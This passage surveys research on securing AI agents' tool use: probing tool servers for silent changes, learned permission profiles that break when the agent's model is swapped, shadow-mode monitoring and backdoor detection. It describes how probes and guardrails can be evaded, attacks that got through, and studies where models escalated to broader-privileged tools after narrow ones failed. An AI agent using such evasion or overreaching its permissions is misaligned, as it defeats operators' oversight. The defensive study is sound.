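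The last group resembles the glibc failures, in which a library changed but the program using it did not. The other four changes happened on someone else's computers, where the user cannot pin any versions.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of these changes, and none of the seven gave an agent an obvious new power. The results show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, but not how often an approved tool becomes dangerous.

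To test the protection itself, the researchers gave an agent 16 tasks and secretly replaced four servers with versions that kept the same definitions but returned some wrong values. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check returned a wrong value, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting nine tasks. Every task counted as a success on the benchmark's measure in both cases, so someone relying on it would not have noticed the replacement.

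### What the probes miss

A probe detects a change in a tool only if it reaches the changed behaviour, so probes can miss a rare change just as a recording can miss a rare path through a program. If the tool now behaves differently for a fraction φ of its possible inputs, m random probes all miss the difference with probability (1 − φ)^m. In one test where 15% of inputs were affected, eight random probes detected the difference in 73% of trials, as the formula predicts.

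Probing cannot detect some differences, no matter how many probes the client sends. In the agent test, all 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculates a property of a matrix that the agent must have created earlier. ProbeID tested it with matrices that did not exist, so both the genuine and the altered versions returned a "not found" result. The other tool converts several measurements at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none used a conversion that differed in the altered version.

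ProbeID can also miss new arguments, because it creates its probes from the schema at the time of approval. Probes recorded before Desktop Commander added the `shell` argument would never set it, so the updated tool could pass them all. Comparing the schemas would catch this change, so a client would need both checks to detect both kinds of change.

Probes also cannot detect behavior that leaves the response unchanged, such as a tool that answers correctly but also sends a copy of the user's messages to a stranger. An attacker who learns the probes can answer them correctly and misbehave on other calls. Tools that change data are also harder to probe, because each probe runs the tool. Testing `create_repository` would create repositories unless the client had a separate copy of the service for testing. In the 11-week study, Chen and colleagues called only tools that read data.

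A full check is slow as well. With the genuine servers, ProbeID made 135,111 test calls for 269 decisions, or about 500 each. Checking only whether responses were identical, instead of measuring how much they differed, needed at most 32 test calls per decision and left about as many wrong values. This worked because the tools in that test normally gave the same answer every time. When Chen and colleagues applied the same simpler check to the last responses from the 11-week study, it refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the other four had only one recorded test call each, too few for the check to refuse them.

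A legitimate update can also change a tool's responses. If ProbeID then refuses the tool, someone has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable and record it as the new reference. This amounts to relearning a profile from responses instead of system calls, and it carries the same risk of approving a malicious update.

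## What happens to an agent's permissions when its model is replaced?

A language model chooses an agent's tool calls, so replacing the model can change the calls even when the tools stay the same. Given the same task, a newer model may pick another tool, fill in different arguments or work in a different order. A profile learned from the old model's calls may then deny legitimate work. It may also include permissions that hardly mattered because the old model seldom used them, but the new model uses them every day.

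*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns profiles of this kind. Users first give the agent ordinary tasks while the system records its tool calls. From the record, the system derives limits on each tool's inputs and a graph of which tools may follow which. The input limits can allow values that were never recorded. For example, the system can turn several recorded email addresses into a pattern that matches any address at the company. The sequence limits are stricter, because the agent can combine recorded transitions between tools in new ways but cannot make a transition that never occurred in the recording. Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, both with GPT-4.1, so their results do not show what happens when another model takes over.

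### One task, two models

The following example is invented, and its profile is simpler than AgentGuardian's. A shop's support agent has to answer "When will order 1182 arrive?" The shop recorded 200 of the agent's runs with the old model. The agent's profile allows only the first tool calls and the transitions between tools that occurred in those runs.

| Step | Old model's usual call | New model's call | Profile's decision on the new call |
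|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | `get_order` | Denied, because no recorded run began with this tool |
| 2 | `get_order` | `track_parcel` | Allowed |
| 3 | `track_parcel` | `query_database` | Allowed, because this transition occurred in one recorded run |
| 4 | `send_reply` | `send_reply` | Allowed, for the same reason |

The last three decisions assume that the first call got through.

The old model always looked up the customer first. The new model finds the order number in the question and goes straight to the order, which is reasonable, but the profile denies it. The profile does allow the database query, which the old model made in only one run out of 200, when the parcel tracking service was down. The new model makes that query in every run to double-check the delivery address, and `query_database` can read every customer's records.

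A list of tool names alone would have allowed all four of the new model's calls, so it would have caused no false denial, but it would not have limited the database queries. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out inputs that occur too rarely in the recording. If the shop had applied the same threshold to transitions, the profile would not have allowed the query, and the agent could not have answered customers when the tracking service failed.

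### How differently do models behave?

In the largest comparison, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. They labelled the kind of behaviour in every step, then used a statistical model to remove the effects of the task and of the harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). Of 318 features, 79 were stable across tasks and distinguished one model from another. For example, newer models planned more.

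So part of an agent's behaviour comes from its model and changes between generations. We can't tell from this how many calls a learned profile would deny, because the labels describe general kinds of behaviour, not particular tools. The differences between models may also be modest, since a feature qualified if as little as 10% of its remaining variation lay between models. Runs of the same model could still differ widely.

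*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models use tools with broader powers than a task requires when narrower tools fail. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios had a task and six tools that could do it, three of them broader than necessary. The narrower tools were made to fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. Within five turns, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 64.9% of the scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 55.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

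If a company's profile allowed both kinds of tool, replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-8B could make the agent use the broad ones more than six times as often, even if the profile stayed the same. Most companies would instead replace a model with its successor, but the eleven models in the study include no such pair.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compares versions of Anthropic's Claude models, but only on a small set of prompts that the researchers ran by hand. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. The models' database and authentication functions remained stable. The changes were in generated text and code, not in tool calls. But if a tool's argument changed format in the same way, a learned pattern for that argument would reject it.

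*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that reliably predicts which individual cases a model update will break. One candidate, based on the probabilities the two versions assign to an answer, worked fairly well on a set of programming problems for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but it was little better than guessing for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A company therefore has to run its tasks on the new model to find out which ones it handles differently.

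### A learned baseline under another model

No published study seems to have learned a permission profile from one model's tool calls and then enforced it on another model. The nearest experiment, in Sanna's *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025), tested attack detectors on 1,198 records of agents running on six models. Half of the records contained a backdoor, a hidden malicious behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Detectors trained on a single model's records classified 92.7% of records from that model correctly, but only 49.2% of records from the other models, which is no better than chance.

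A permission profile might do better than the detectors, which relied partly on timing. Timing varied greatly between models, but a profile ignores it. The features that described sequences of calls remained stable, but they are summary figures, such as the number of different pairs of consecutive calls in a run. In the invented example, both models make four calls with three different consecutive pairs, so these figures are identical even though the profile denies one of the new model's calls.

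When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and told it which model had produced each record, accuracy returned to 90.6%. *Divergent Paths* (2026) also found that variety in the training data helps. It tested a system that learns from agents' records to tell successful runs from failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system scored about 0.86 on models it had been trained on. On a new model, it scored 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two. But it failed on unfamiliar kinds of task, however many kinds it had been trained on.

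These results suggest recording the actions of several models before building a profile. The drawback is a longer list of permissions, since a purely learned profile allows everything that any of the models did.

Rules may survive a model replacement better if they describe the task rather than one model's habits. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into automatic checks on tool calls and kept the rules unchanged when Llama replaced gemma as the agent's model. Among the simulated attacks that the benchmark flagged as successful, a malicious call had actually got past the checks in one case with gemma and two with Llama, all in travel tasks. The benchmark missed other attacks that got through. In banking tasks, attackers diverted payments to known payees, and in nine workspace cases with Llama, deletions that attackers had ordered went ahead. These figures cover only attacks, so they do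 not show whether the rules denied more legitimate calls after the change.

### What an agent does after a denial

When a model is replaced, as when glibc is updated, someone else changes the component that chooses the requests, while the list of permitted requests stays the same. But the two components respond differently to a denial. When glibc 2.33 received ENOSYS for `faccessat2`, it always tried `faccessat` next, and anyone could check this in its source code. An agent receives the denial as text, and the model determines what the agent does next. In the invented example, the agent might call `find_customer` and carry on, give up, or look for the order with a more powerful tool. A false denial can therefore change what an agent does instead of stopping it.

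In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If a profile wrongly denies a narrow tool but allows a broad one, it may push the agent towards the broad one, so a stricter profile could leave the company less safe. However, the tests used temporary faults, and a model may react differently to a message saying that the rules forbid a call.

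*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) shows why the effect of a denial is hard to measure. The researchers had the model produce a request once and submitted it under four sets of permissions, so that only the permissions differed. If the request was denied, the model saw the denial and could make one more decision. These later decisions were based on different information under different permissions, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

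A mode that only logs violations has the opposite limitation. It records the calls the profile would deny but lets them through, so the log can't show what the agent would have tried after a denial. A company therefore also needs to test the new model with the profile enforced.

Static analysis like Chestnut's would not help either. For an agent, it would list every tool the client offers and every argument each tool accepts. The list would be accurate, but it would not restrict the agent.

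### How many runs are enough?

A program with a given library usually makes the same system calls each time it repeats an operation, but *Chronicle* (2026) reports that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the earlier sequence of calls. Model outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and the data that tools read may change between runs.

Chronicle, a testing tool, can remove the second source of variation by answering calls from a recording. In a full replay, which calls no model, it reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times. With a new model, however, the recording helps only until the agent makes a call that isn't in it. In the invented example, a recording of the old model's usual run could answer the new model's first two calls, but not its database query.

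Because a model's behavior varies between runs, comparing two models requires repeated runs of each. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an existing tool that runs agents several times and uses Fisher's exact test to judge whether two versions differ. Suppose the old model meets no denials in 20 runs and the new one meets three in 20. The new model's denial rate is 15%, but if the two models were equally reliable, the test gives a 23% probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. The new model would have to meet five denials to reach the usual 5% threshold, or six if each model ran 100 times.

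A single denial of a legitimate call shows that the profile is missing an entry, so repairing it doesn't require a statistical test. The test is useful for deciding whether the new model causes more trouble than the old one did, and whether to postpone the replacement.

### Suspending the agent and starting again

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a procedure specifically for a new model version. Their system is meant for financial institutions and works as follows:

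1. It suspends the agent as soon as it detects the new version.
2. It discards the agent's baseline and its store of recent production records.
3. It tests the agent with the new model and builds a new baseline.
4. It reinstates the agent only if the agent passes.

The procedure allows no exceptions for agents in the two higher risk classes. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that comparing a new model with an old baseline could cause false alarms or, worse, "a false sense of coverage".

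The system builds its baseline by converting the agent's written reasoning into numbers and averaging them over many approved runs, rather than by listing permitted calls. It then measures how far later reasoning departs from that average. An agent could write similar reasoning and still call different tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

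Starting the procedure again requires at least 500 runs for an agent in the highest risk class, 200 in the middle class and 50 in the lowest, and people must review at least 10% of them. For the 17 agents in the simulated company, this comes to at least 3,550 runs, and people would have to review at least 355 of them. If all 17 agents used the same model, one release would suspend them all at once.

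In the simulation, the monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. But the reasoning consisted of artificially generated numbers, the alterations were large, and the researchers did not simulate a change of model.

A company that discards a baseline can still keep the recordings behind it, which it would need if it returned to the old model. For the memories that agents store between sessions, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) similarly recommends testing the new model on the old memories and keeping the original history where the rules allow it.

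### Watching without blocking

A company that can't suspend its agent could let the new model work while the profile only logs its actions. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber with such a shadow mode. A language model first reads the agent's code and product requirements and drafts a list of requests the agent should accept. After deployment, the system observes real traffic without blocking anything and adds legitimate kinds of request that the draft missed. On the researchers' own benchmark, it classified 95.9% of cases correctly, compared with 85.7% for a general-purpose filter.

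Persona Guardrail checks what users ask and what the agent answers, but not the tool calls in between. In the invented example, it might detect no change, since both models can receive the same question and give the same answer. A company could apply the same shadow mode to tool calls, but it would lose protection just as it does in complain mode.

### Replaying earlier cases

After the shadow period, someone has to revise the profile without breaking what already worked. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a guardrail, a set of rules that allows or refuses each of an agent's actions. A language model proposes changes to the rules after mistakes. A checking program rejects any proposal in which two rules could give opposite decisions on the same action. It also replays earlier cases that the old rules decided correctly and counts how many the new rules get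 wrong. A new rule takes effect only after enough cases have supported it.

VEPA is designed to break as few earlier cases as possible, but it may accept new rules that break some if they repair enough failures. On a mixture of three benchmarks, it scored about 0.86 out of 1 for correct decisions, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. Without the checking program, the score fell by 0.13.

These cases need only one replay each, because the rules always give the same decision on the same recorded action. But the recorded actions come from the old model. In the invented example, every recorded run begins with `find_customer`, so the old profile would pass a replay and then deny the new model's first call. Replaying earlier cases can show that a revision preserves old decisions, but someone must add the new model's calls to test whether the profile suits it.

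The evidence for a rule could become outdated in the same way. VEPA estimates a rule's error rate from all the cases the rule has covered so far. If a new model uses the same tool for other purposes, those cases are weak evidence of the rule's future accuracy. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the models that run the guardrail and propose its rules, but they did not test a change in the agent's own model.

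### Testing in stages

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these steps for robots. Before a robot receives a new version of a skill, the system checks whether existing programs can still call the skill, whether the current rules still restrict it sufficiently, whether it behaves differently, and whether the robot can still recover from a failure. The new version then runs in a sandbox and in shadow mode before it takes control. The system continues to monitor it afterwards and can restore the old version.

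Qin and colleagues tested the staged procedure on a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random starting points. When they installed every new version without it, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the staged procedure, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults that sandbox tests alone missed, and restoring the old version worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

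These are the strongest test results among the four proposals, but only the skills changed in those tests, while the agent using them stayed the same. Replacing the model changes how the agent uses every skill.

### Noticing that the model has changed

All of this assumes that the company knows when to revalidate. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models over the internet, with one researcher scoring and the other checking the evidence. All nine companies used versioned names. Five documented names that refer to one fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one described in its safety documents.

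DeepSeek has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 while replacing the model behind that name several times. An agent that uses the name gets the new model even if the company running the agent changes nothing. A provider can also alter the hidden instructions, the safety filters or which model handles each request without changing the version name. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system detects a new model by asking the provider for the version, so such a change would not trigger its procedure for new versions. Its monitor might still flag the agent if the agent's written reasoning shifted far enough.

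Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in which an effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and they inferred the change from the model's behaviour. The model was also judging other models' work, not calling tools.

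Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose or re-evaluate a change when it affects a model's capabilities, its measured behaviour or certain components of the service. Until providers do so, a company could regularly run a fixed set of tasks and compare the agent's tool calls with those from earlier runs, much as ProbeID compares tool responses. The company would need enough runs to distinguish a change from ordinary variation.

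Choosing a fixed model version, where the provider offers one, postpones the problem. A company can keep a copy of an old C library, but it loses access to a hosted model when the provider withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that withdrawals have forced a commercial system that handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month to replace its model roughly every 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that replacing a retired model in open-source applications took a median of 63 changed lines in five files for agents, compared with six lines in two files for programs that only send prompts. Those figures exclude the work of testing what the new model does with its permissions.
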